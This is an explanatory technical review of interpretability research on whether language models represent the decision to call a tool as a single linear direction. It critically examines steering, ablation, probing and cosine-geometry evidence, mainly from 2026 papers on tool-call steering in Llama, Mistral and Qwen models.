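# Does the linear representation hypothesis hold for behaviour triggered by the prompt?

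## The hypothesis and what it would mean for behaviour triggered by the prompt

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that language models encode concepts as directions in their internal activations. If it holds for a concept such as "this text is in French", then some fixed vector represents French, and adding that vector to the activations makes French output more likely. Researchers like the idea because it would let them use linear algebra to work out what a model is computing and to change what it does. Most of the evidence concerns concepts that models learned in training, such as sentiment, truth or grammatical gender. It is less clear what to expect when the trigger or the content of a behaviour appears only in the prompt. Tool use is the usual example. A developer describes a weather service in the prompt, and the model either writes a request to that service or answers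 directly, though the service may never have appeared in its training data.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of d numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, and it can be treated as a vector in d-dimensional space. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so the vector at layer 24 is the token's starting vector plus the contributions of the first 24 layers. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

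### From word arithmetic to a hypothesis

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the idea to a 2013 finding by Tomas Mikolov and co-authors that word vectors satisfy king − queen ≈ man − woman. The same "male to female" vector seemed to lead from king to queen and from man to woman. The pattern was less consistent than its fame suggests. GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

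The present wording dates from 2022, when Nelson Elhage and co-authors wrote that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lewis Smith pointed out in 2024 that this could mean all the features a network uses are linear directions (the strong form) or that some are (the weak form). A single counterexample refutes the strong form, and the survey lists several, such as days of the week that lie on a circle. Lee and colleagues complain that nothing can refute the weak form, because a defender can always reply that the failed feature was not one of the "some". They propose stating the hypothesis for one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset at a time. On that view, failing to find a direction for tool calls would not refute the weak form, and finding one in one model would provide little evidence about the next.

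The best-known formal version comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They start from three loose ideas: a concept is a line in the space, a concept is something a linear read-out can measure, and a concept is something one can change by adding a vector. To connect them they write the model's last step as

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y)),

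where λ(x) is the final vector for the text x and γ(y) is the stored vector for the word y. A concept, for them, is any factor of the output that can vary while everything else stays fixed, as gender does between "king" and "queen". The concept has a direction in word space if γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and all similar differences point the same way, whatever their lengths. The measuring idea then follows in one line, since softmax gives

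log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

The right-hand side is a linear read-out of the text's vector along the gender direction. They define a second direction, for changing the output, from pairs of texts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". They prove that adding this direction raises the odds of "queen" over "king" and leaves the odds of an independent concept, such as a capital letter, unchanged. The directions for reading and changing are in different spaces, and they coincide only under the causal inner product, a way of measuring angles that makes concepts that vary independently perpendicular.

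In LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, Park and colleagues checked 27 concepts and found aligned word pairs for all but one, the relation between a thing and its part. Their theory covers only the final vector. They leave open whether it extends to intermediate layers, where most of the experiments on tool calls intervene. The 2023 version also requires concepts with a natural opposite, which calling a tool has (not calling one) but picking the weather tool out of forty does not. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal.

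### Representing a feature and reading it out

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis differently, into linear representation and linear access. Linear representation means that the hidden state is a sum z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, where zᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present in the text and aᵢ is that feature's vector. Linear access means that zᵢ can be approximately recovered by taking the dot product of the hidden state with some vector bᵢ.

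The vector that adds a feature to the hidden state can differ from the vector that reads it out. Their illustration has two features, "cat" and "happy"; the numbers here are made up. If a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (1, 1), a text about a happy cat has the hidden state (2, 1). The read-outs are b_cat = (1, −1) and b_happy = (0, 1). Each is perpendicular to the other feature's vector, so it measures only its own feature, and both return 1 on this text. But b_cat points 45 degrees away from a_cat. Adding b_cat to make a text more about cats would raise the cat reading by 2 and lower the happy reading by 1, while adding a_cat would raise the cat reading by 1 and leave the happy reading unchanged.

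Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's representing vector and its read-out vector can be almost perpendicular while every feature remains readable. This requires long vectors; if all of them have length close to 1, the two nearly coincide. Linear access also requires more dimensions. If at most k features are present at once, the number of dimensions a model needs grows roughly in proportion to k when any decoding method is allowed, and roughly with k² when the decoding has to be linear.

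Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make a similar distinction using a change of coordinates. If all hidden states h are rewritten as h′ = Ah, a vector v added to them becomes Av, while the weights w of a read-out become A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. Both v and w are lists of d numbers, so they are easy to treat as the same kind of thing, and published work often does.

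### How a tool call works

A tool is a program outside the model, such as a web search, a database or a code interpreter. The model cannot run it and can only write text in an agreed format, which the surrounding software recognises and acts on. The prompt therefore includes a scaffold, which consists of instructions about the model's role, a description of each tool's name, purpose and arguments, and a template for the format. It also includes the user's request, such as "Do I need an umbrella in Leeds?" To call a weather tool, the model writes an opening marker, the tool's name and the argument "Leeds". The software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model then makes another call or answers the user. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026) denotes the set of tool descriptions by {τ₁, …, τ_N}, a call by the pair (τᵢ, αᵢ) of a tool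 and its arguments, and the result by τᵢ(αᵢ).

The first choice in this sequence is whether to call a tool at all, and some models make it unusually easy to study. Qwen3, a family of open models, opens every call with a dedicated tool-call token. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) runs the 8-billion-parameter version without its visible reasoning, so that this token comes first in the output exactly when the model calls a tool. The decision can then be read at the last position of a prompt several hundred tokens long, by checking whether the tool-call token has the highest logit there. In other set-ups the choice has to be measured differently. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) instructs its models to start each step with a heading such as "Search" or "Reasoning", and takes the hidden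 state at the marker that opens the heading.

It follows from the softmax formula above that, leaving aside a normalisation step, the log-odds of the tool-call token against any other token are a linear function of the final vector in every such model, whatever the model has learned about tools. Finding a linear read-out of the decision at the top of the network is therefore not evidence for the hypothesis. The hypothesis is a substantive claim only about earlier layers, where several layers of non-linear computation still lie between the hidden state and the output.

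### Three ways to depend on the prompt

The prompt may supply the content of a behaviour. A tool's name, arguments and purpose may appear nowhere in the training data, so the model would have to construct any direction for "call this tool" from the description in the prompt, whereas a direction for French can already be stored in the weights. For this reason Chen and colleagues doubt that the usual assumptions apply to tools.

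Often, though, the prompt only triggers a behaviour the model already knows. For example, the model may have learned to call tools in training, and the prompt only determines whether it needs one, as it would for a question about tomorrow's rain but not for one about the meaning of "drizzle". Ordinary stored concepts work in much the same way, in that a French sentence in the prompt activates the model's existing representation of French.

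The prompt can also define a word or relation. A user may say that "red" means "stop talking" for the rest of the conversation, or give a few examples from which the model has to infer an invented rule. The model may already store a meaning for the word that competes with the new one.

In tool use, the prompt describes the tools, but a trained tendency to call tools may well be stored in the weights. Qwen3's tool-call token has its own learned vector, and the model learned during training when to produce it. "Call a tool now" could therefore be as ordinary a stored concept as "write in French". If researchers find one direction for whether a model calls a tool, that result would fit the original hypothesis. It would be more surprising to find a direction for which of several newly described tools the model calls.

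### Methods

Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates. They average (3, 1) just before a tool call and (1, 1) just before a plain answer.

The mean-difference vector is the first average minus the second, v = (2, 0). Computing it takes no training. Gong and colleagues average the differences within matched pairs of prompts, which gives the same vector.

A linear probe is a classifier trained on labelled hidden states. It learns weights w and an offset b, and predicts a call when the score w·h + b is above zero. With w = (1, 0) and b = −2, the score is +1 for the average calling state and −1 for the average answering state. Researchers often evaluate probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

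Four other methods change the hidden state while the model runs. Write u for v scaled to length 1, here (1, 0).

| Method | New hidden state | Applied to (1, 4) | Applied to (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, strength α = 1 | h + αv | (3, 4) | (1, 2) |
| Directional ablation | h − (h·u)u | (0, 4) | (0, 2) |
| Clamping to c = 3 | h − (h·u)u + cu | (3, 4) | (3, 2) |
| Activation patching | the state from another run, here (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |

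Steering shifts every state by the same amount, so the two states stay as far apart as before. A negative α shifts them in the opposite direction. Ablation and clamping erase any difference between the states along v. Patching replaces the whole state, including the second coordinate. Gong and colleagues use patching to locate the decision. They copy one hidden state from a run that ends in a call into a run that does not, run the remaining layers, and count how often the first token flips. A flip shows that the copied state carries the decision, but not that the decision lies along one line within that state.

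Papers use "removal" for different operations. Gong and colleagues subtract the whole vector, which moves the average calling state from (3, 1) to (1, 1), the average answering state. Directional ablation, which Chen and colleagues call orthogonalization, sets the component along the vector to zero. This moves the average calling state to (0, 1), past the answering average, so a zero component is not necessarily neutral.

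Cosine similarity, cos(p, q) = p·q / (‖p‖‖q‖), compares the directions of two vectors. It is 1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It depends on the choice of coordinates. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but stretching the first axis by two turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6. If the next computation halves that axis before using it, the model's output stays the same. Park and colleagues make this point about the final vector, where offsetting changes to the text vectors and word vectors leave every probability unchanged. Yao and colleagues find the problem worst inside attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, because a head's internal vectors can be rescaled freely without affecting the model's output. The residual stream can't be freely rescaled in this way, so cosines there are more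 reliable, though they still assume a geometry that the hypothesis doesn't specify.

### Five tests

The evidence in this field comes down to five kinds of test, and a direction can pass some while failing others.

The weakest version is reading, in which a researcher trains a probe on some hidden states and tests it on new ones. A good score shows that the information is linearly accessible, but not that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues describe this as the difference between forming a representation and using it. Probes also pick up anything correlated with the label. If French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for French would partly be a probe for gender. A probe for tool calls may likewise rely on the word "latest", because requests containing it tend to need a search.

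Steering tests whether a direction has a causal effect. If adding the vector produces tool calls where there were none, something along that vector influences the decision. A graded response is more convincing than a single flip. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), the same group that studied headings, raise the call rate steadily from near 0% to over 90% by increasing the steering strength. Gong and colleagues also track the tool-call token's logit. They divide the rise that steering causes by the normal gap between prompts that lead to calls and prompts that do not, so a value of 1 means steering closes the whole gap. Adding any large vector disturbs a model somehow, so the natural control is a random vector of the same length. Even with that control, successful steering does not establish that the model relies on this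 direction without steering.

Removing the component along the vector is a better test of whether the model normally relies on it. If calls stop, the model's normal way of producing a call depended on that component at that layer. Other directions may matter just as much, though, and the removal may have damaged the model more generally, so the researcher also needs to check that it still answers sensibly. If calls continue, the result is also hard to interpret, because a second direction that was left in place may carry the same information.

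A transfer test checks whether a vector from one setting works in another, such as with new tools, different wording or a long conversation already under way. If it does, the vector is unlikely to be capturing only a quirk of the prompts it came from. Transfer also helps distinguish content from trigger. A vector that works on tools it was not computed from, as the one in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates* does, cannot owe its effect to the description of any one tool. That is evidence for a general direction for calling, but not for a separate direction for each tool. How much a transfer result shows also depends on what the researchers readjusted. In their tests on new kinds of tool, Gong and colleagues keep the direction fixed but rescale the vector's length for each domain.

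Checking for consistent geometry is the most literal test of the hypothesis. If a concept is one direction, individual cases should line up with it, and vectors from different datasets should roughly agree. The check on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 was a test of this kind, and it used random word pairs for comparison. The comparison is essential because almost any two unrelated vectors are close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique that Satvik Golechha and co-authors posted on the forum LessWrong, argues for this reason that the perpendicular concepts in Park's work are weak evidence of what the model has learned. Good alignment with a direction also doesn't show that the model uses it.

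A behaviour can fail the geometry test and still pass the steering test. Suppose the activations for two pairs of prompts differ by (2, 3) and (2, −3). The average difference is (2, 0), and its cosine with each difference is only 0.55, which looks like a poor fit. But if the later layers respond only to the first coordinate, adding (2, 0) has the same effect as adding either difference. In *Controlling Tool Use*, Chen and colleagues report a similar result for tool calls, where a vector reliably changes the behaviour but the individual differences do not line up with it.

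## A tool-use vector that controls behaviour but lacks clean geometry

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues reported this mismatch between control and geometry at a workshop on AI agents, using a separate steering vector for each of three tools. They suggest it arises because tools exist only in the prompt, so the weights hold no direction for them. The steering result is fairly secure, at least for mathematics. The explanation is weaker, because most of the odd geometry could also appear if the model represented the choice linearly.

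### The argument and a reply

Because tools are absent from the weights, Chen and colleagues predict that the hidden states that precede tool calls will have irregular geometry if nothing in training pushed them towards one common direction.

One could reply, as with Qwen3's tool-call token, that the weights may still store a general tendency to call tools, and that this tendency could have its own direction.

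The benchmark that Chen and colleagues use provides some evidence for this reply. In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) measured how often models call tools they do not need. When free to choose whether to use tools, GPT-4o made 0.27 calls per mathematics question and the smaller GPT-4o-mini made 2.55. Qian and colleagues then fine-tuned open models on worked solutions that explain when a tool is necessary. Mistral-7B went from 3.90 calls per mathematics question to 0.60, and Llama-3.1-70B from 3.53 to 0.94. On vague requests, where asking the user for details is useful, Mistral-Nemo went from 1.80 calls to 3.34, so training did not simply discourage calls. The rate of tool use therefore depends heavily on the weights. However, Qian and colleagues trained and tested these models on the same tools, so the result doesn't establish a general tendency that extends to unfamiliar ones.

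The heading study also uses tools that models have met many times in training: running Python code, searching the web and asking the user a question. The prompt specifies little more than which heading each tool goes under. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether a model can build a direction for a tool it knows only from a description.

### How they build the vector

Each heading opens with the marker "###", as in "### Reasoning" or "### Code". The hidden state at the marker depends only on the text so far, so it can contain whatever in that text makes one heading more likely than another, but not the heading's name, which comes after the marker.

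GPT-4o wrote the 60 transcripts, 20 for each of three kinds of task. Chen and colleagues then recorded the hidden states of each of the five models under study as it processed the transcripts. The labels "tool" and "reasoning" therefore reflect GPT-4o's choices, which the other models might not have made.

For transcript i and tool k, they average the states at all the "Reasoning" markers, average the states at all the markers for that tool, and subtract:

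Δₖ,ᵢ = (mean Reasoning state)ᵢ − (mean state for tool k)ᵢ.

The vector vₖ is the average of these differences over the transcripts. Each transcript contributes one difference, so a transcript with ten reasoning steps has the same weight as one with two. Subtracting within a transcript also removes much of what is specific to its topic. However, the sample is small. Only the mathematics prompt offers the "Code" heading, so the Code vector comes from at most 20 transcripts.

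By this definition, vₖ points from the tool state towards the reasoning state, so adding it should suppress tool calls. The paper's text sometimes gives the opposite direction, but its equations and results both match this one. Chen and colleagues add vₖ at full length, at one layer, and only at the heading markers. In a separate experiment, they ablate it at the same markers.

### What adding and ablating the vector did

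The five models range from Mistral-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. The tasks are 400 mathematics problems ("Math"), 100 questions that mix stable facts with changing ones ("Time"), and 100 requests that leave out details only the user knows ("Intention"), all from SMART's test set. Chen and colleagues steer with the Code vector on Math, the Search vector on Time and the AskUser vector on Intention. The table gives the average number of tool calls per question as baseline / vector added / vector ablated.

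| Model | Math | Time | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.90 / 0.56 / 4.82 | 1.67 / 1.12 / 2.92 | 3.80 / 2.34 / 4.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.93 / 0.35 / 2.25 | 2.05 / 1.50 / 3.87 | 3.77 / 1.32 / 4.20 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 2.35 / 0.52 / 2.66 | 1.19 / 1.20 / 1.87 | 1.80 / 1.64 / 3.05 |
| Mistral-Small (24B) | 1.55 / 0.13 / 2.21 | 1.73 / 1.48 / 3.20 | 2.52 / 1.81 / 3.62 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.53 / 0.82 / 4.31 | 2.08 / 1.90 / 2.99 | 2.71 / 2.47 / 3.59 |

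Adding the vector lowers the count in 14 of the 15 combinations. The exception is Mistral-Nemo on Time, where the count rises from 1.19 to 1.20. The effect is by far the largest on Math, where models often use code they do not need. Ablating the vector raises the count in all 15 combinations.

Both interventions reduce accuracy. Adding the vector lowers Mistral-Small's accuracy on Math by more than ten points (76.0% to 65.4%), while the other four models lose between 1.5 and 4.3. On Time, it lowers every model's accuracy by 10 to 14 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss on Time to missing searches, since a model can't answer questions about current events from old training data. Missing searches can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-Nemo loses 12 points on Time while searching as often as before, and ablation, which increases the number of searches, lowers accuracy there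 by 9 to 15 points.

The baseline is a more likely explanation. All 15 baseline counts in the table are identical to those Qian and colleagues published a year earlier for their own tool prompt. Chen and colleagues say they compare against that prompt, but that they had to write different prompts for their own runs because the method needs headings. The differences in the table therefore combine the effects of the vector and the new prompt.

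The paper's appendix contains one comparison that keeps the prompt fixed, for Llama-3.1-8B on Math. With the heading prompt and no steering, the model makes 3.15 calls per question (the main table has 1.93). Adding the vector reduces this to 0.225 in one run and 0.170 in another. Accuracy goes from 50.75% to 49.5% in the first run and 52.5% in the second. The suppression is therefore stronger than in the main table, with almost no loss of accuracy. For most of the other combinations of model and task, the size of the vector's own effect is unknown.

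A smaller concern is that Chen and colleagues seem to have chosen the layer using the same questions on which they report results, which would make the results look somewhat better than they should. They tried every layer and chose the point where the number of calls stops falling steeply, which lies between 45% and 60% of the way through each model. They give the average number of calls at that layer, for example 0.95 for Mistral-7B and 0.82 for Mistral-Nemo. Weighting the steered results in the table by the sizes of SMART's three test sets, which they do not do themselves, gives the same averages for all five models, up to rounding. The curves flatten after the chosen layer, so the bias is probably small.

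### Whether the vector only suppresses a word

Chen and colleagues tested whether a vector computed at heading markers only makes the word "Code" less likely. Using Llama-3.1-8B, they kept the vector and renamed the tool's heading. Adding the vector removes 91.5% of calls under the heading "Compute", close to the 94.6% it removes under "Code", but 70.3% under "Action_B" and 55.5% under "Execute". Accuracy does not fall meaningfully under any of these names. The vector therefore does more than suppress one word, but its effect is not consistently stronger for headings closer in meaning to "Code", since "Execute" is closer than "Action_B".

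Chen and colleagues also changed the format to JSON, in which the model writes a structured record with an "action" field instead of a heading. The vector from the heading format still removes 63.9% of tool calls in JSON, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 33%. A vector computed from JSON transcripts removes only 15.5% of calls in the heading format. In JSON, it removes 72.9% of calls, but accuracy falls from 33% to 1% because the model's output is often malformed. They conclude that the vector is sensitive to the format and only partly transfers.

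Even with these controls, the vector may mainly make the model write "Reasoning", because it is the reasoning state minus the tool state. Chen and colleagues renamed the tool headings but apparently kept "Reasoning". A vector that promoted this word would still reduce calls under "Action_B", because the model has to choose one heading or the other. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (April 2026) gives some support for this possibility. It finds that steering is stronger for concepts already aligned with the model's output, and explains this by how an added vector projects onto the vectors for output words. This is relevant here because the word right after a heading marker determines whether the model calls a tool. Renaming "Reasoning" as well would be a simple test.

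### What the cosines measure

Chen and colleagues ran the models without steering and measured the cosine between the steering vector and the hidden state at each heading marker. They expected the tool states to have consistently negative cosines. The cosines of the reasoning states clustered tightly around zero, while those of the tool states were mostly negative but widely spread, often with two peaks, and some were positive. In Llama-3.1-70B, the tool states were also nearly perpendicular to the vector, and their cosines were hard to distinguish from those of the reasoning states. The researchers take this as evidence against a stable direction for tool use, and suggest that steering still works because the format reduces the whole decision to one token.

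A small made-up example, not taken from the paper, shows why cosines near zero are weak evidence for this. Let the reasoning state be (10, 1) and the tool state be (10, −1). The steering vector is their difference, (0, 2). Its cosine is 0.10 with the reasoning state and −0.10 with the tool state, so it is nearly perpendicular to both. Yet the sign of the second coordinate separates the two states perfectly, and adding the vector to the tool state gives the reasoning state. If the shared coordinate were 100, the cosines would shrink to 0.01 and −0.01, but separation and steering would work exactly as before.

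The cosine between a raw hidden state and a vector depends on how much of the whole state lies along that vector. At a heading marker, most of the state is probably the same whatever comes next, because the token is always "###" and the surrounding format hardly changes. Subtracting this shared part, here (10, 0), gives cosines of 1 and −1. Chen and colleagues do not mention subtracting an average before taking cosines.

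The linear hypothesis does not imply the expected negative sign either. If the projections had been measured on the same states used to compute the vector, the tool states' average projection would be lower than the reasoning states' by the vector's length, ‖v‖, but both averages could still be positive. For example, if the average reasoning state is (10, 5) and the average tool state is (10, 3), the vector is (0, 2), and both states have a positive cosine with it.

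### What two peaks could mean

The two peaks are harder to dismiss, because a shared component would narrow the spread of the tool states but would not produce two peaks. They could come from mixing different tools. Chen and colleagues don't specify, in the main text or the appendix, how they pooled the tool steps or whether they compared each step with its own tool's vector. If the plots combine Code, Search and AskUser steps and compare them all with one vector, the combined plot could have several peaks even if each tool's states formed a tight cluster.

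A rough calculation, again not from Chen and colleagues, suggests how far apart the clusters would be. It assumes that the reasoning states are perpendicular to the vectors, as the plots suggest, and that the tools' vectors and states have similar lengths. The cosine between one tool's vector and another tool's steps should then equal the cosine for the first tool's own steps multiplied by the cosine between the two tools' vectors. Chen and colleagues report cosines between tools' vectors from 0.324 to 0.643. If Code steps had a cosine of −0.30 with the Code vector, the other tools' steps would have cosines between about −0.10 and −0.19. That would produce more than one peak, but all of them would be below zero, so it doesn't explain the tool states with positive cosines. Those could come from differences between the tasks' prompts, or between a first call and a repeated one.

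If two peaks remained after plotting each tool separately, they could still help predict which tool calls steering fails to prevent. Suppose half the tool states are at (10, −1) and half at (10, −5), the reasoning state is at (10, 1), and the model calls a tool whenever the second coordinate is negative. The decision is still linear, because one threshold separates all the tool states from the reasoning state. The average difference from the tool states to the reasoning state is (0, 4). Adding it moves the nearer group to (10, 3), which prevents the call, but moves the farther group only to (10, −1), where the model still calls a tool. Checking whether the remaining calls come from the farther peak would be more informative than the shape of the plot alone.

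### How similar the tools' vectors are

Chen and colleagues also compare the three tools' vectors with each other. In every model, Code and Search are the most similar pair. The researchers think this makes sense because code and search both send a well-defined input to an outside system, whereas AskUser addresses a person. They consider all the similarities low and conclude that different tools have largely distinct internal signatures.

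Whether a cosine of 0.324 is low depends on what it is compared with. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation is about 0.016, so even the smallest reported cosine is about twenty standard deviations above zero.

However, random directions are too lenient a baseline here, because all three vectors contain a reasoning state. Suppose the average states for Reasoning, Code and Search form an equilateral triangle, so that no two are closer together than any other two. The Code and Search vectors are the two sides that meet at Reasoning, so the angle between them is 60 degrees and their cosine is 0.5. The shared reasoning term alone can therefore produce a cosine of about 0.5.

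The reported values lie on both sides of this figure. If the two vectors have equal length, the tool states are 0.85 times as far from each other as from Reasoning at a cosine of 0.643, and 1.16 times as far at a cosine of 0.324. A strong signal common to all tools would bring their states close together and push the cosines towards 1. There is no sign of such a signal in these vectors, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' conclusion. We can't rule out a weaker common signal from this comparison, since noise from so few transcripts also lowers the cosines. In their later study of the decision to call any tool, Chen and colleagues found a single direction that works across tools.

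The other measure gives less support to the idea of distinct signatures. It takes the 10% of coordinates with the largest absolute values in each vector, then divides the number that the tools share by the number that appear in any of the sets. This ratio, called Jaccard similarity, ranges from 0.108 to 0.228 for pairs and from 0.042 to 0.068 for all three tools. By chance, two random sets would share 1% of all coordinates and together cover 19%, for a ratio of 0.01/0.19 ≈ 0.053. Three random sets would share 0.1% and cover 27.1%, for a ratio of about 0.004. The reported overlaps are therefore two to four times chance for pairs and eleven to eighteen times chance for all three.

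In other words, two tools share between 19% and 37% of their largest coordinates, compared with 10% by chance. This is still not strong evidence of a common mechanism, because some coordinates in a language model tend to be large whatever the text is about, so vectors for unrelated concepts would probably overlap more than random sets do. The overlap also adds little to the cosines, since a cosine of 0.6 would by itself imply an overlap of about 0.18 if the coordinates were normally distributed. These baselines are also not from the paper. A better comparison would use vectors for other pairs of headings from the same transcripts, such as "Reasoning" and "Final Response".

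### Reading and steering at 70 billion parameters

The near-perpendicular states in Llama-3.1-70B could have meant that the largest model has no linear representation of the choice. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing the mean-difference vector with four other directions, all scaled to the same length. Two were a linear probe trained to tell Code markers from Reasoning markers and a whitened mean difference, which gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot. The other two were controls, a random direction and a probe trained on shuffled labels. They measured how well each direction separates the two kinds of marker, then steered with it on 200 Math problems.

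| Direction | AUROC | F1 | Calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.945 | 0.481 | 0.235 | 69.5% |
| Whitened mean difference | 0.961 | 0.481 | 0.405 | 69.0% |
| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.235 | 69.5% |
| Random | 0.614 | 0.361 | 1.680 | 74.0% |
| Probe on shuffled labels | 0.631 | 0.332 | 1.755 | 73.5% |

The probe predicts the coming heading perfectly, so the information is linearly accessible, and Chen and colleagues withdraw any suggestion that the model lacks a readable encoding. But the probe's direction is a weak steering vector. Compared with the random direction, it reduces calls by 26%, whereas the mean difference reduces them by 86%. They conclude that the best direction for reading differs from the best one for control at this scale, which they see as consistent with the idea that tools have no stored direction.

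Even the mean difference separates the headings well, with an AUROC of 0.945. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms at one cut-off, is only 0.481. A high AUROC with a low F1 usually means that the direction ranks cases well but the cut-off is in the wrong place. Here the cut-off may have put every state in the same class, which would explain why the whitened version has the same F1 despite a different AUROC.

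Part of the probe's perfect score may come from the format. The prompt requires the model to begin every answer with "Reasoning" and to continue reasoning after a tool returns a result. A probe could therefore score well by detecting whether the marker is the first one or whether tool output has just appeared. Such a cue would predict the heading without causing the model to choose it, so steering along it would have little effect. Chen and colleagues do not report a control for position.

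The gap between reading and steering also appears without tools. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used a family of directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is the covariance of the hidden states within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w_λ is the mean difference. As λ shrinks, the direction increasingly avoids coordinates that vary a lot within a class, as a good probe should. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

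In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for reading was not the best one for steering. The best reading directions had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. For truthfulness, they had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best reading direction steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two did better than both, though much of that advantage disappeared when the texts for reading and steering matched. The 70B results follow the same order as the truthfulness results, with reading improving and steering weakening from the mean difference to the whitened version to the probe.

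An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the two classes differ on average by (2, 1), and within each class the standard deviation is 2 for the first coordinate and 0.2 for the second. The second coordinate separates the classes much better, so the best probe points almost entirely along it, in roughly the direction (0.02, 1). If the states are normally distributed, the probe's AUROC is above 0.999, compared with 0.81 for the mean difference. Now suppose the later layers respond only to the first coordinate. Adding the mean difference moves that coordinate by 2, while a step of the same length along the probe's direction moves it by less than 0.05.

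*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) starts from the same diagnosis and restricts probes to the directions that have a large effect on later computation. This substantially improves steering, while median accuracy in detecting the concept falls only from 93.8% to 90.4%. This suggests that unrestricted probes use signals that predict the concept but have little influence on what the model does.

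The mean difference is not always the better steering vector, though. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies conflicting instructions in the prompt, such as requests for both JSON and plain text, in Llama-3.1-8B. The mean difference separated the cases best, but steering with it raised the study's main score only from 0.132 to 0.156. Steering with the average of four probes, each trained on a different conflict, raised it to 0.530. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, a May 2026 paper on medical errors, lists gaps between reading and steering in several other fields and cites one reverse case, where steering works but reading fails. The gap appears for truthfulness as well as for behaviour that the prompt triggers, so its presence at 70B is not evidence that tools lack a stored direction.

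### Why ablation raised tool use

The claim that the vector controls tool use in both directions depends on ablation, because Chen and colleagues do not report subtracting the vector to encourage calls. They explain the rise in tool use after ablation by supposing that ablation removes a component that suppresses tool use in the unsteered model. This explanation requires the states at heading markers to have a positive component along the vector.

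Their own plots suggest instead that ablation should reduce tool use. Most tool states have a negative component along the vector, and setting it to zero is the same as adding a positive amount of the vector, which suppresses calls. The reasoning states' components are already close to zero, so ablation should leave those states roughly where they are. Ablation could still shift a reasoning state enough to matter even when its cosine is close to zero. In the earlier example, it moves the reasoning state from (10, 1) to (10, 0), halfway to the tool state. The outcome depends on where zero lies relative to the model's usual states, and Chen and colleagues later found that zero was on the side that favours calling in two other models.

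Chen and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and point out that the plots describe unsteered runs, whereas ablating one step changes everything that follows. This could raise the number of tool calls without making the model more likely to call a tool at any single decision. The measure is calls per question, so it rises when a model uses a result poorly and tries again. Qian and colleagues describe models that repeat the same search or rerun code with the same error. Accuracy falls under ablation for every model on both Math and Time, which is consistent with more failed attempts.

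The change of prompt is a simpler explanation. Llama-3.1-8B with ablation makes 2.25 calls per question on Math, which is more than the published baseline of 1.93 but 29% less than the 3.15 it makes with the heading prompt and no steering. This is the only case where the appendix gives a matched baseline, and here ablation appears to have reduced tool use, as expected from the plots.

Llama-3.1-70B, by contrast, makes 4.31 calls per Math question under ablation and 1.68 when steered with a random vector. If the random vector leaves its behaviour roughly unchanged, then ablation does increase the number of calls this model makes. Running all five models with the heading prompt and no intervention would show which of the 15 increases are due to ablation.

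## One direction for whether a model calls a tool

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported a single vector that controls whether a model calls any tool at all. They conclude that this decision has one linear direction even though the tools come from the prompt, which is close to the opposite of what they suggested in the heading study a month earlier. The steering results are convincing, but fixing the component along the vector gives near-complete control in one model and very little in another.

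### Computing the vector

The prompt describes three tools (a web search, a calculator and a Python interpreter) in the model's native tool-calling format, and says that the model may use them but does not have to. The questions come in equal parts from PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and works; GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems; and two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, sorting words and working out dates. For each question q, Chen and colleagues compute

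s(q) = log P(tool-call token | prompt containing q),

the log-probability that the model's first token opens a tool call. This takes one pass through the model and no generated text. Some calls begin later in an answer, so they use generated answers whenever they report actual call rates.

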